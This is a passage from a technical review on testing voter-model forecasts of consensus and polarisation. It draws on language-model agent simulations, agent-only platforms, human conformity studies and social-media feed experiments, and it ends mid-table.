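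Piao and colleagues also tried to undo a split. They took the population discussing party allegiance at round 35 and changed one feature for five rounds. Giving every agent random partners lowered polarisation by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2. Telling agents to be open-minded lowered it by 11.8%, and adding influential accounts that sent neutral messages lowered it by 8.8%. They conclude that changing the network does little once camps have formed. However, their score is the average distance from neutral, so a population that unanimously holds one extreme view scores as high as one split between two extremes. Five rounds is also short, since the voter model with q = 2 and two equal camps of 500 needs about seven sweeps to leave the even split, even if everyone can meet everyone.

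### Changing the rewiring probability

Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, built a rewiring probability into their simulation and compared the results with real networks. They used posts from X about COVID-19 vaccination and the war in Ukraine, and posts from Bluesky about the 2024 US election. For each dataset they kept about 1,000 of the most active users and gave each agent one user's posts as its history.

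At each step, a randomly chosen agent reads a few posts and writes a new one, which may express a changed opinion. With probability p, it then reviews its contacts, drops one and follows one of five candidates, so the number of links stays constant. In the basic version, the candidates are random strangers. The language model chooses whom to drop and whom to follow, but the code sets how often this happens.

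This p differs from the rewiring probability in the voter model, where an agent acts only on disagreement and changes either its opinion or a contact. Here an agent can do both in one turn, and it may drop a contact who agrees with it. To compare the two, a forecaster would have to count the agents' actions. If agents dropped 10 disagreeing contacts while 5 agents changed their opinion, the comparable p would be 10/15, or 0.67, regardless of the p set in the code.

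In the vaccine data, modularity, which measures how sharply a network separates into communities, fell faster when p was higher, whereas the voter model forecasts more separation as p rises. Two differences probably explain the conflict. The simulation started from real networks that already had strong communities, while the running example starts from random links. Also, random strangers often belong to other communities, so following one tends to connect communities. Agents can remain just as selective about opinion while the network loses its old communities, because when opinions are evenly split, at least one of five strangers agrees with the agent 97% of the time.

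The runs were also too short to test an end state. With about 1,000 agents, 2,000 steps are about two sweeps, and at p = 0.2 each agent reviewed its contacts 0.4 times on average. By comparison, the running example with q = 2 and p = 0.2 takes about 22 sweeps to leave an even split.

The source of the suggested contacts also affected modularity. In the vaccine data, it ended at 0.745 when the software suggested users whose posts resembled the agent's own, 0.711 for friends of friends, 0.689 for random strangers and 0.679 for the most distant users in the network. Friend-of-a-friend suggestions also caused the largest rise in what Gu and colleagues call stance polarisation, the gap between the shares for and against. This gap is the size of the opinion balance m, so a rise means one side pulled further ahead. Veider and colleagues found that friend-of-a-friend rewiring left opinions more evenly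 balanced, but their populations started evenly split, whereas most users in the vaccine data already supported vaccination.

The next table gives the simulations' error in modularity relative to the real networks, and the share of correct predictions among users who actually changed their stance. Gu and colleagues' two baselines are random changes and an equation in which users average their contacts' opinions and drop the contact whose opinion is furthest from their own.

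| Dataset | Modularity error: random | Modularity error: equation | Modularity error: five language models | Correct stance: random | Correct stance: equation | Correct stance: five language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.026–0.029 | 33% | 34% | 34–40% |
| Ukraine | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.019–0.023 | 33% | 41% | 39–46% |
| US election | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.016–0.024 | 33% | 40% | 37–45% |

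The language models reproduced the communities better than the equation did, but were only slightly better, and sometimes worse, at predicting where people who changed their minds would end up. Accuracy over all users is typically 80–90%, because most people never change their stance and predicting no change is usually right. On the election data, the equation also reproduced the average distance between users, and how often users linked to others with similar opinions, more accurately than every language model.

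The p that best reproduced each real network was 0.03 for the election, 0.2 for vaccination and 0.5 for Ukraine. These values come from fitting the network's shape, and nobody checked them against how often real users unfollowed anyone. The vaccination simulation with GPT-4o mini also brought the main communities closer together, while the real ones stayed apart.

Gu and colleagues gave all five models the same sequence of rewiring prompts, and the models often made different choices. Any two dropped the same account 58–74% of the time and followed the same account 44–55% of the time, compared with 20% for random picks from five candidates. In a separate simulation without real data, most agents began near neutral on vaccination. ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters, while Gemini agents moved towards agreement in favour of vaccination. Gemini often wrote neutral or supportive posts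 even when told to oppose vaccination, so peer influence may explain little of this agreement.

### Choosing what agents hear

In other experiments, a rule set by the experimenters determines whom each agent sees. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, relinked every agent after each round to the five agents whose stated opinions were closest to its own original stance. They took the starting stances from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion, and mixed language-model agents with agents that follow an averaging formula in nine proportions. Echo chambers formed in every mixture because of the relinking rule, not the starting network. Yet populations of language-model agents were less polarised than those that followed the formula, largely because the language-model agents gave up their original positions. Agents can thus become linked to more like-minded agents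 while opinions across the whole population move closer together.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, found a similar separation in 991 simulations of 100 agents each, in which agents could follow and unfollow one another. The feed ranked posts by this score:

score = [w₁·(1 − |reader's opinion − author's opinion|/6) + w₂·(popularity and recency)] × boost

Opinions ran from −3 to 3, and the boost applied to authors whom the reader followed. For a reader at 2, the opinion term is 0.83 for an author at 3 and 0.33 for an author at −2. The feed favoured agreement, but unlike a feed that hides disagreeing contacts outright, it could still show the reader a popular post from the other side. Populations with varied personalities held a wider range of opinions and were less segregated into camps. Populations whose members had similar personalities tended to agree, and mostly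 heard from others like themselves. A forecaster who measured only the spread of opinions would rank these populations in the opposite order from one who measured only segregation.

Contact with like-minded agents can also change opinions. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reported that agents who talked only to their own side could drift towards extreme positions. In Piao and colleagues' language-model populations, agents became more extreme after hearing from allies more radical than themselves. A voter model leaves out this effect, because an agent whose contacts all agree with it never changes its opinion.

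Contact with opponents did not reliably moderate agents either. In some of these populations, agents who met opponents became more extreme on average, which no positive value of q can describe. When the researchers let agents in a polarised population hear only from moderate opponents, polarisation fell by about 2%. In Cau and colleagues' debates, however, links between camps favoured convergence, perhaps because the topic was an abstract puzzle and not party politics.

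*Decoding Echo Chambers* placed agents on three kinds of network, used a recommendation algorithm to choose whom they heard, and found that active and passive nudges could both reduce echo chambers. This result and the interventions of Piao and colleagues concern how agents can be steered. They don't show the level of exposure at which a population changes from one end state to another, which a voter forecast would predict.

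### One shared feed, private feeds and community feeds

How a feed divides its audience also determines how well a simple forecast can work. Itkin tested this by replacing a population with one average agent and measuring how the forecast error changed as the population grew. The agents' responses came from curves fitted to DeepSeek's answers.

Itkin compared three feeds. With a shared feed, every agent sees the same figure, such as the share of the population that supports A. With private feeds, each agent's figure is off by its own random amount. With community feeds, everyone in a community sees the same wrong figure, and the error differs between communities.

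To see why this matters, suppose each account chooses A with a probability equal to the share shown in its feed. The true share is 50%, and the private and community figures are typically off by 10 percentage points. The forecast for the whole population is 50%. The table gives the average size of the forecast error in percentage points.

| Feed | 1,000 accounts | 1,000,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
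| One shared feed | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Private feeds | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| 80 community feeds | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 community feeds | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Private errors cancel because they are independent. Five community feeds contain only five independent errors, so adding accounts hardly helps. The error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of communities. A forecaster can correct the calculation by treating each community as a separate population with its own feed.

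Itkin's main test used decisions about spending and working in a simulated economy. Spending responded to the feed almost in a straight line, and all five of Itkin's predictions held. The response for work levelled off at high values, and even its private-feed error stayed at 0.018 for every population size from 100 to 3,200, because the average of a curved response differs from the response to the average. The power rule has the same property. With q = 2, an account that sees 50% disagreement switches with probability 0.25. If half the accounts see 40% and half see 60%, their probabilities are 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26. Adding accounts doesn't remove the extra 0.01. At q = 1 the response is a straight line, so there is no difference.

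Itkin then applied the method to opinions, using the two feeds of OASIS, a simulator of social media. A forecast based on the average agent worked when the whole population saw a single leaderboard of popular posts. It failed when each community saw posts matched to its interests, and the error again depended on the number of communities. It failed completely in a model of AgentSociety, another simulator, where agents respond to their neighbours and remember past conversations. Two opposing camps of equal size average out to neutral, so a forecast based on the average predicts no polarisation.

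The main pattern held for 12 of 13 sets of answers, which came from models by five companies. The exception was GPT-4o mini. The simulated agents were all fitted curves, so the tests show when averaging works for a known response, but not whether live agents keep to that response. In a voter forecast, the consensus times for a fully connected population therefore apply to a shared feed. A feed that separates communities needs the two-group calculation, in which a split can last when q is above 1.

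### What agent-only platforms record

On some social platforms all the accounts are agents, and researchers can observe them without assigning any contacts. The largest is Moltbook, a forum where about 2.6 million registered agents post, comment and vote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, measured how similar its posts were by converting them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The average content of a day's posts soon stabilised, but individual posts stayed diverse. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. Agents also didn't move towards the kinds of posts that had earned them the most votes.

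If opinions behaved like this, agents would almost never copy each other, and a voter model would forecast no change. But text similarity is a poor measure of opinion. An agent can change its mind on one question while its posts on everything else stay the same, and posts for and against the same proposal may count as similar because they share a topic. The links in the study record who commented on whom each day, so a link can disappear without an agent unfollowing anyone.

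Other studies of Moltbook record even less of what a forecast needs. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that the top 10% of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions. This helps with one input, the unevenness in agents' numbers of contacts, which shortens the consensus time when agents copy their contacts. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) measures the network's shape and the sentiment of posts. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) examines sentiment across replies and notes that reply links show association, not causal intent.

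Chirper.ai, an older platform, has data on who follows whom. Hashemi and Macy studied 32,000 of its agents over a year in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*. The accounts that an agent followed were on average 1.91 times as similar to it as random accounts were, and the ratio was above 1 in every period. Agents were already similar to these accounts when they chose to follow them, so later influence can't explain all of the similarity. Hashemi and Macy also report social influence among the agents, whereas Li and colleagues found almost none on Moltbook. The follow records could give a rewiring rate, but estimating q would also require each agent's stance on a fixed question before and after it read its contacts' posts.

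### A test of both p and q

No published study appears to have measured both p and q in one population of language-model agents and then tested the predicted transition or the time to reach an end state. Piao and colleagues have published much of the data needed to do so, including who interacted with whom and how opinions changed in each round. A forecaster could use these records to estimate how often agents changed sides at each share of opposing partners, and how often they moved to a new partner. The five-point opinion scale complicates this because neutral agents belong to neither side. Replacement partners were also chosen at random, which raises the rewiring probability at which the voter model predicts a split.

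A new experiment could follow the voter model more closely. It would start with 1,000 agents, each with 8 random contacts, split evenly between two opinions. On each turn, the code would prompt an agent to decide, with probability p, whether to replace a contact who disagrees with it, and otherwise whether to change its own opinion. If the agent chose to replace the contact, the code would pick a new one who shares the agent's opinion, as Min and San Miguel's rule requires.

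Before the run, the researchers would ask single agents each of the two questions 200 times for every number of disagreeing contacts from 0 to 8. These 3,600 queries would give one response curve for switching and another for unfollowing. If the two curves have different values of q, the published thresholds no longer apply, and the forecast has to come from a simulation that uses both. If agents nearly always follow the majority, as the newest models in Itkin's tests did, the power rule won't fit, and the simulation should use the measured curves directly.

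Suppose both curves give q = 2. The voter model forecasts consensus at p = 0.3 and two separate camps at p = 0.6, with an abrupt change near 0.47. Below that point, it also forecasts how long the population takes to leave the even split, which increases with p. The researchers should record these forecasts first and then run each setting perhaps 20 times, because they can't estimate a probability from one run. A run of 200 sweeps with 1,000 agents takes 200,000 queries, so 20 runs at each of four settings take 16 million. Replacing most live agents with the measured curves would reduce the number of queries, provided that a few live runs confirm that the curves are an adequate substitute.

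Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, warn that many simulators entangle their components, which makes it hard to tell which component produced a result. They recommend changing one component while holding the others fixed. In this experiment, only p should change between settings, and one setting should have p = 0 to show how the same agents behave with fixed contacts. Swapping the opinion labels in half the runs, as De Nobili did, would show whether the labels' wording affects which opinion wins.

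The researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as separation. Rare random changes of mind can reconnect two camps, so complete fragmentation may never last even if the voter model is otherwise right. They could, for example, count the camps as separate when the share of links between disagreeing agents stays below 1% for 20 sweeps, so that they don't reject the forecast because of a few stray links.

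## Checking forecasts against people on real feeds

A country or a platform has only one history, so researchers who study people compare a voter model's patterns with election records or measure the model's inputs one at a time. These inputs include how people respond to a majority, how often they unfollow others, and how a different feed changes their views.

### Voter models and elections

*Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues, 2013) applied the linear voter model to US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. Each agent lives in one county and works in the same county or another, in proportions taken from census data on commuting. Half the time, an agent copies a random resident of its home county, and otherwise it copies someone who works in the same county as it does. A supporter of B who lives where 40% support A and works where 60% do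 therefore switches to A with probability 0.5. Random copying errors represent the media and every other influence that the model leaves out.

In real election results, the standard deviation of vote shares across counties stays at about 11 percentage points from one election to the next, and the similarity between two counties falls with the logarithm of the distance between them. Copying alone would slowly erase the differences between counties, because commuters carry opinions across county lines. Too much noise would widen the differences and destroy the similarity between neighbours. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues chose the noise level that keeps the standard deviation at 11 points, so matching it is no evidence for the model. The model also reproduces the way similarity falls with distance, which is better evidence because they did not tune it to do so.

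They also started the model from the 2000 results and forecast the 2004 results. The ratio between the forecast and actual deviations from the national average was between 0.6 and 1.5 for 80% of counties, and between 0.9 and 1.1 for congressional districts. Counties' voting patterns change little in four years, so a forecast of no change might have done as well. The model is not meant to predict which party wins.

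These researchers assumed q = 1 rather than fitting it. The steady spread across counties is evidence against a large q. With q = 2, a county that splits 60–40 would come close to unanimity within about ten sweeps if left to itself. They estimate that ten sweeps is also the time between two elections, and real counties stay divided for decades. But that estimate depends on q = 1, so a population with a higher q that reconsiders less often could look similar.

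Later work supports the approach but does not settle the value of q. *Persistence in voting behavior* (2015) reproduces geographical and temporal patterns in vote shares with the same two mechanisms, commuting and imperfect copying. *Voting Contagion* (2016) fits a peer-influence model to county results from 1920 to 2012 and finds that the strength of influence varies between states and over time, so a value from one period may not suit another. According to *Social Influence with Recurrent Mobility with multiple options* (2018), the model remains unproven where one side's share is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of consensus need the model to work in that range.

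### How people respond to a majority

Laboratory studies disagree about whether people follow majorities more or less than in proportion to their size. According to Starnini and colleagues, social impact theory implies an exponent below 1, while theories of conformist transmission imply one above 1. Experiments on social impact usually recruit people without strong prior opinions, while those on conformist transmission often set people's existing judgements against those of their peers. *Majority rules*, a review of the experiments, finds no decisive evidence that either theory fits better than a straight line.

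Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, tested the response outside the laboratory. Visitors to Edinburgh Zoo could answer a question about animal research by writing or drawing on a card. Sixteen earlier cards hung above the desk, and the researchers varied the share of written ones from 0% to 100%. Across 738 usable cards, the share of visitors who wrote rose almost in a straight line with the share of written cards on display. When the display had only drawings, an average of 38% of visitors wrote. The researchers' fitted line rises from 41% for a display with only drawings to 93% for one with only text.

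The fitted line matches a model in which about half the visitors copy a random card from the display and the rest follow their own taste, which favours writing 85% of the time. The copying half behaves like the linear voter model. But personal taste flattens the response, and near an even split its steepness is only about 0.6 on the scale where q and β can be compared, so a lead would not sustain itself. Claidière and colleagues predict that if each display came from the previous visitors' cards, writing would settle at roughly 80% even if the first display had only drawings.

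Eguíluz, Masuda and Fernández-Gracia (2015), in *Bayesian decision making in human collectives with binary choices*, reanalysed two experiments in which people chose between a right and a wrong answer after seeing how many earlier participants had chosen each. One had 62 people answering 100 questions face to face, and the other had 104 people answering 120 questions online. The researchers fitted several formulas. One of them has an exponent like q:

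P(A) = (d + a)^e / [(d + a)^e + (d + b)^e]

Here a and b are the numbers of earlier answers for each option, and d and e are fitted. The exponent e was 1.95 face to face and 1.52 online. In both experiments d was nearly 4, which weakens the response when there are few earlier answers, so these values of e alone are not clear evidence that q is above 1. The next table gives the steepness near an even split when a person sees 8 answers, as an account in the running example would.

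| Formula | Face to face | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent formula above | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Bayesian formula, which uses the difference a − b | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| Straight line plus the person's own lean | 0.77 | 0.74 |

All three formulas fit to within about 3 to 6 percentage points, and the straight line fits best in both experiments. In the straight-line formula, a person's own lean counts as much as two or three other people's answers. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so a forecaster can't use them to predict whether a majority would grow or shrink with 8 contacts.

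People also responded more steeply to the same share when they saw more answers. Under the Bayesian formula, the steepness passes 1 when people see about 7 answers face to face or about 14 online. A feed that shows hundreds of reactions could therefore produce a self-sustaining majority among people who would stay mixed if each saw only a few friends' opinions. But people were answering quiz questions with correct answers, and they may follow a crowd more readily on facts than on politics.

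### How often people switch and unfollow

Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026), in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, estimated a response from 165,400 Twitter accounts in the 2022 debate about climate change. They used retweets to classify each account as pro-climate or denialist every week. An account's chance of holding the pro-climate opinion the next week followed the S-shaped tanh rule, with terms for its own leaning and its reluctance to change. (Their β is twice the β used here, because they leave out the factor of 2 in the log-odds.) Simulations with the fitted values reproduced the year's opinion changes, but this is weaker evidence than a forecast because the values were fitted to the same data.

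The method may make accounts look more like their neighbours, and more stable, than they are. It derives an account's opinion and its contacts' opinions from the same retweet network, so some agreement between them is built in. Each network covers three weeks and starts one week after the previous one, so consecutive measurements share two of their three weeks.

About 2.5% of accounts switched sides in a week between January and March, and about 1.3% did between July and September. Accounts with few interactions switched more than 3% of the time, while moderately connected accounts switched less than 0.5% of the time. In a voter model where the number of contacts doesn't affect how an account responds to the mix of opinions around it, only differences in that mix could explain the gap between these two groups.

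The overall balance changed mainly because new accounts joined. Pro-climate accounts had a clear majority in the first period, with m above 0.3, and the two sides were about even in the second. Of the 114,000 accounts in the second period, 77,400 were new, and 60% of those were denialist. Among the accounts that stayed, m was still about 0.25. A voter model with a fixed population would not have reproduced most of the shift, however accurate its q.

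The rewiring probability p is harder to estimate because doing so requires records of both dropped contacts and changed opinions. Studies of unfollowing give only the overall rate at which people cut ties. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked whom 2,467 Twitter users followed between March and October 2023. These users cut 4.33% of their ordinary ties over the period, or about 0.68% a month, but only 0.52% a month of their ties to accounts that had shared health misinformation. On the Chinese platform Weibo, people cut 2.53% of ties in one month of 2012, and 40% of users unfollowed someone, according to *Mining Unfollow Behavior in Large-Scale Online Social Networks via Spatial-Temporal Interaction* (2019).

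A rough calculation from these rates doesn't give a usable p. If an account with 8 contacts drops each of them at the Twitter rate and changes its opinion as often as the accounts in the climate debate, dropped contacts make up 34% to 49% of its changes in contacts and opinion. At the Weibo rate, they make up 65% to 78%. Min and San Miguel's simulations put the threshold for fragmentation at p = 0.47 for q = 2 and p = 0.68 for the linear model, so the estimates allow either consensus or fragmentation.

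The true p could be lower, because people unfollow for many reasons besides disagreement. *Why Did They #Unfollow Me?* (2018) lists bursts of posts, dull topics and trivial details of daily life. The true p could also be higher, because errors in classifying accounts count as changes of opinion.

The number of contacts also matters. Users in the Twitter sample followed about 2,060 accounts each. With that many contacts, the same calculation gives a p above 0.99, but the threshold for fragmentation also rises very close to 1. A forecaster would need to know how many of those accounts a user hears from on the issue.

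People nevertheless follow accounts that agree with them more often than they would by chance. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (2026) finds this pattern in follow networks and, more weakly, in reply networks. Since people drop few contacts, much of the sorting probably happens when they decide whom to follow. In the voter model, agents choose a new contact only to replace one they have dropped, whereas real users can add like-minded accounts without dropping anyone.

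### Converting sweeps to calendar time

The forecast in calendar time is the number of sweeps multiplied by the time between reconsiderations. The table gives this forecast for 1,000 accounts that start evenly split.

| Each account reconsiders | q = 2, all in contact (14 sweeps) | q = 2, 8 contacts (24 sweeps) | Linear, all in contact (693 sweeps) | Linear, 8 contacts (809 sweeps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
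| Every 5 minutes | 70 minutes | 2 hours | 2.4 days | 2.8 days |
| Every day | 14 days | 24 days | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Every month | 14 months | 2 years | 58 years | 67 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 5.6 years | 9.6 years | 277 years | 324 years |

The first row suits software agents that run continuously. The last row uses Fernández-Gracia and colleagues' estimate of ten sweeps per four-year election cycle, which they obtained by comparing the drift in county results over several elections with the drift in simulated results.

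Switching rates give another estimate of the interval between reconsiderations. In the linear model with 8 contacts and an even split, an account that reconsiders switches 43% of the time. If 1.3% to 2.5% of accounts switch in a week, as in the climate debate, each account reconsiders about once every 17 to 33 weeks. The election estimate, once every 21 weeks, falls within this range. The agreement is encouraging but may be luck, because much less than 43% of what accounts see in a polarised debate disagrees with them. If only 5% did, the same switching rates would mean that each account reconsiders every two to four weeks.

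People also differ in how often they reconsider, and a single interval leaves this out. Masuda, Gibert and Redner showed that consensus time in the linear model depends on the average interval between reconsiderations, not the average rate. Suppose half the accounts reconsider weekly and half once a year. The average interval is 26.5 weeks, so 693 sweeps take about 350 years. A forecaster who averaged the rates would get an interval of two weeks and forecast 26 years.

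Long forecasts also assume that the same people stay. In the climate data, 64% of the accounts from early 2022 were still active six months later. At that rate, half would be inactive after a little over nine months, before the end of even the 14-month forecast for q = 2. Forecasts for an open platform more than a few months ahead therefore need arrival and departure rates and an estimate of newcomers' opinions.

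### Experiments that change the feed

Field experiments can show whether a feed causes changes in people's views, because researchers assign the feeds at random. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several such experiments on Facebook and Instagram for three months. Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. In another Facebook experiment, they removed reshared posts. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users.

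The changes to the feed were large, and the chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platforms, but none of the experiments detected an effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Starnini and colleagues caution that Meta had special measures against misinformation during the election, so the results may not apply to the platforms' normal operation.

Experiments on X have found that reranking feeds can change affective polarization. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked the feeds of 1,256 US users during the 2024 campaign. The users installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other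 party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for seven days moved such posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

Moving the posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, and users rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Adding posts raised exposure by 23% and made ratings 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues estimate that shifts of this size take about three years to occur in the US population. But these ratings measure feelings about a party, and a person can dislike opponents less without changing sides, which is the only change a voter model represents.

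In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 US users of X to spend seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among those who had used the chronological feed before, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and hostility between parties did not change. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on opinions.

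The lasting effect on whom people followed may explain this asymmetry. Users who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% versus 8.0%), and conservative accounts then took up a larger share of their chronological feed as well. If most Facebook users already followed the accounts the algorithm favoured, turning it off in 2020 would have changed little. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the study could not measure, and the effect of switching the algorithm on is estimated from the 1,206 participants who started with that feed.

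For the models, this result suggests that a feed can act as a common source that favours one side, and that its effect remains after the feed is removed because the feed has changed the network. The algorithm promoted conservative posts to users of both parties, but the opinion changes came mainly from Republicans and independents. The strength of the common source in a forecast should therefore depend on each account's existing opinion.

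Other experiments point to effects that a two-opinion model leaves out. Starnini and colleagues describe a British study in which people discussed immigration policy over video. Opinions became more extreme after talks in like-minded groups, and hostility towards the other side fell after talks in mixed ones. They also describe a Twitter experiment in which conservatives became more conservative after following a bot that shared posts from the other side.

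### Why these experiments cannot time a consensus

Consensus time is a property of a whole population, but these experiments treated scattered individuals. The participants' contacts kept their usual feeds, so they resisted any change in a participant's opinion as much as before. Suppose a new feed raised q from 1 to 2. A small lead would grow at a rate of 0.5 per sweep if every account had the new feed, but the drift equation gives a rate of only about 0.001 if one account in a thousand had it. In a population of 1,000, that is no stronger than chance. The effect on consensus would be almost undetectable even though the treated accounts had changed exactly as the model assumes.

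The experiments are also short in model time. If people reconsider an issue monthly, seven days are a quarter of a sweep, seven weeks are 1.6 sweeps and three months are 3 sweeps. Even if everyone in the running example had a feed that produced q = 2, seven weeks would raise a typical early majority from about 516 accounts to 523. A survey comparing two groups of 2,500 people has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so it would probably miss this 0.7-point change.

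A single measurement at the end of a study cannot show whether an effect continues. The rise from 19.6% to 25.2% on X means about 7% of those who would otherwise have disagreed took the view within seven weeks. At a constant pace, half of them would take it in about 16 months. But only 23.4% held the view among participants who had used the algorithmic feed before the study and stayed on it. The comparison is imperfect because those users differ from the others in education and habits, but it suggests the effect levels off early.

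A platform could run a better test by assigning feeds to whole communities with few links between them and asking the same members the same question every month for a year or more. With 40 communities of about 1,000 people, half on each feed, researchers could compare how fast leads grow and how many communities settle on one side. They would also need to record unfollows, since the forecast depends on p. Until someone does this, researchers can use the feed experiments to estimate how strongly a feed pulls on an individual, but not to confirm a forecast date.

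### People who share an AI assistant

People who ask a chatbot questions or accept its suggestions while writing take opinions and wording from a source that many others also use. This can make people more alike even if they never read one another's posts. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

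Other studies measured the similarity of the writing itself. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, about 300 people wrote short stories. Readers rated the stories written with ideas from a language model more highly, but those stories also resembled one another more. In 2025, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt more Western writing styles.

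All three experiments measured the effect of a few pieces of writing, and two of them concern wording or ideas, which can become more uniform while opinions stay divided. They do suggest how to add an assistant to a voter model. Suppose an account takes the assistant's answer in a share s of its turns and copies a contact otherwise, as in the linear model, and the assistant favours A in a share a of its answers. The share x of accounts that hold A then changes on average as

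dx/dt = s(a − x)

From any starting point, the population moves towards the assistant's balance of opinions, and the gap halves every 0.69/s sweeps. With s = 0.1 and a = 0.8, the running example goes from 500 holders of A to about 650 in 7 sweeps and settles near 800. If the assistant always favours A, the last holder of B disappears after about 62 sweeps, compared with 809 without an assistant. If people reconsider monthly, those times are about five years and 67 years. An assistant that favours each side half the time delays the loss of either opinion, because it keeps supplying whichever one is becoming rare.

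A forecaster can measure a by asking the assistant the question many times, in the words users would choose. Estimating s requires an experiment like that of Jakesch and colleagues, with a follow-up weeks later to check whether the change lasts, and data on how often people consult an assistant about the issue.

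## When two opinions are too few

A binary voter forecast assumes that there are only two options, that they are equally attractive, that each agent has one opinion, that the reasons behind it don't matter, and that earlier events don't change how agents respond. Language-model populations often violate these assumptions. Some violations affect only the forecast of which opinion wins, and others affect the forecast of the end state or the time taken to reach it.

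### Options that are not equal

In language-model populations, the topic can affect the outcome more than the starting split does. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, gave 30 agents the same starting attitudes on each of eight claims and let them read and rewrite one another's opinions for 33 rounds. On a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average attitude fell by 0.15 on the claim that childhood MMR vaccination causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has cut childhood mortality. Swapping labels reveals a bias towards a word, but relabelling can't cancel this lean because it comes from the claim itself.

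The same lean affects agents told to argue for one side. Nasim and Fay also added campaigners for and against each claim. On MMR, the campaigner assigned to support the claim argued that it was false in 97% of its messages. A forecaster who adds a stubborn agent or a one-sided news source to a model should check which side it actually argues.

Agents can also converge without influencing each other. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents answer a questionnaire about electric-car subsidies in each of 20 rounds, with or without discussion. At the start, the standard deviation of their positions was 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Opus 5 agents ended at 0.16 with discussion and 0.14 without it. GPT-4.1 agents ended at 0.34 with discussion but drifted apart to 0.60 without it. Fitting a voter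 model only to the discussions would lead to the Opus agents' agreement being attributed to copying, even though they converged about as much without discussion.

Language-model agents also tend to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), 140 agents debated the rebuilt-ship puzzle that the experiments on segregated networks also used. When opinions started evenly spread or at the two extremes, the population came to agree with the prompt's statement, whether it said the ship "is the same" or "is different". According to the published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), agents accept a peer's opinion more readily the more it agrees with the statement. When 101 of the 140 agents began in strong disagreement, Mistral agents still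 moved towards agreement, but Llama agents stayed on the side of disagreement, so the starting split kept some influence in one of the two models.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, offers a test that separates the model's lean from mutual influence. The experimenter starts many populations at different average opinions, lets them interact, and regresses the final average on the initial one. To see why this works, suppose each agent updates by the rule

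new opinion = γ·(average of contacts) + η·p + (1 − γ − η)·(starting opinion)

where γ is the weight on contacts, p is the position the language model favours and η is the pull towards it. If all agents are equally influential, the population's average settles where m* = γm* + ηp + (1 − γ − η)m₀, with m₀ the starting average. Solving for m* gives

m* = (1 − κ)·m₀ + κ·p, with κ = η/(1 − γ)

The slope of the regression is 1 − κ, and the bias, the average shift from start to finish, is κ(p − m₀). If η = 0.12 and γ = 0.4, then κ = 0.2, which is larger than η because agents pass the pull on to one another. With these values, a population that starts at m₀ = 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a favoured position of p = 20, ends at 60. A slope near 1 with no bias indicates that the agents average one another's opinions. A slope near 0 indicates that the outcome hardly depends on where they started.

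Yang applied the test to a 2023 result from Chuang and colleagues, who found that networks of language-model agents converge on scientifically accurate views and attributed this to a built-in bias towards accuracy. The next table shows the bias for four models on six claims, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
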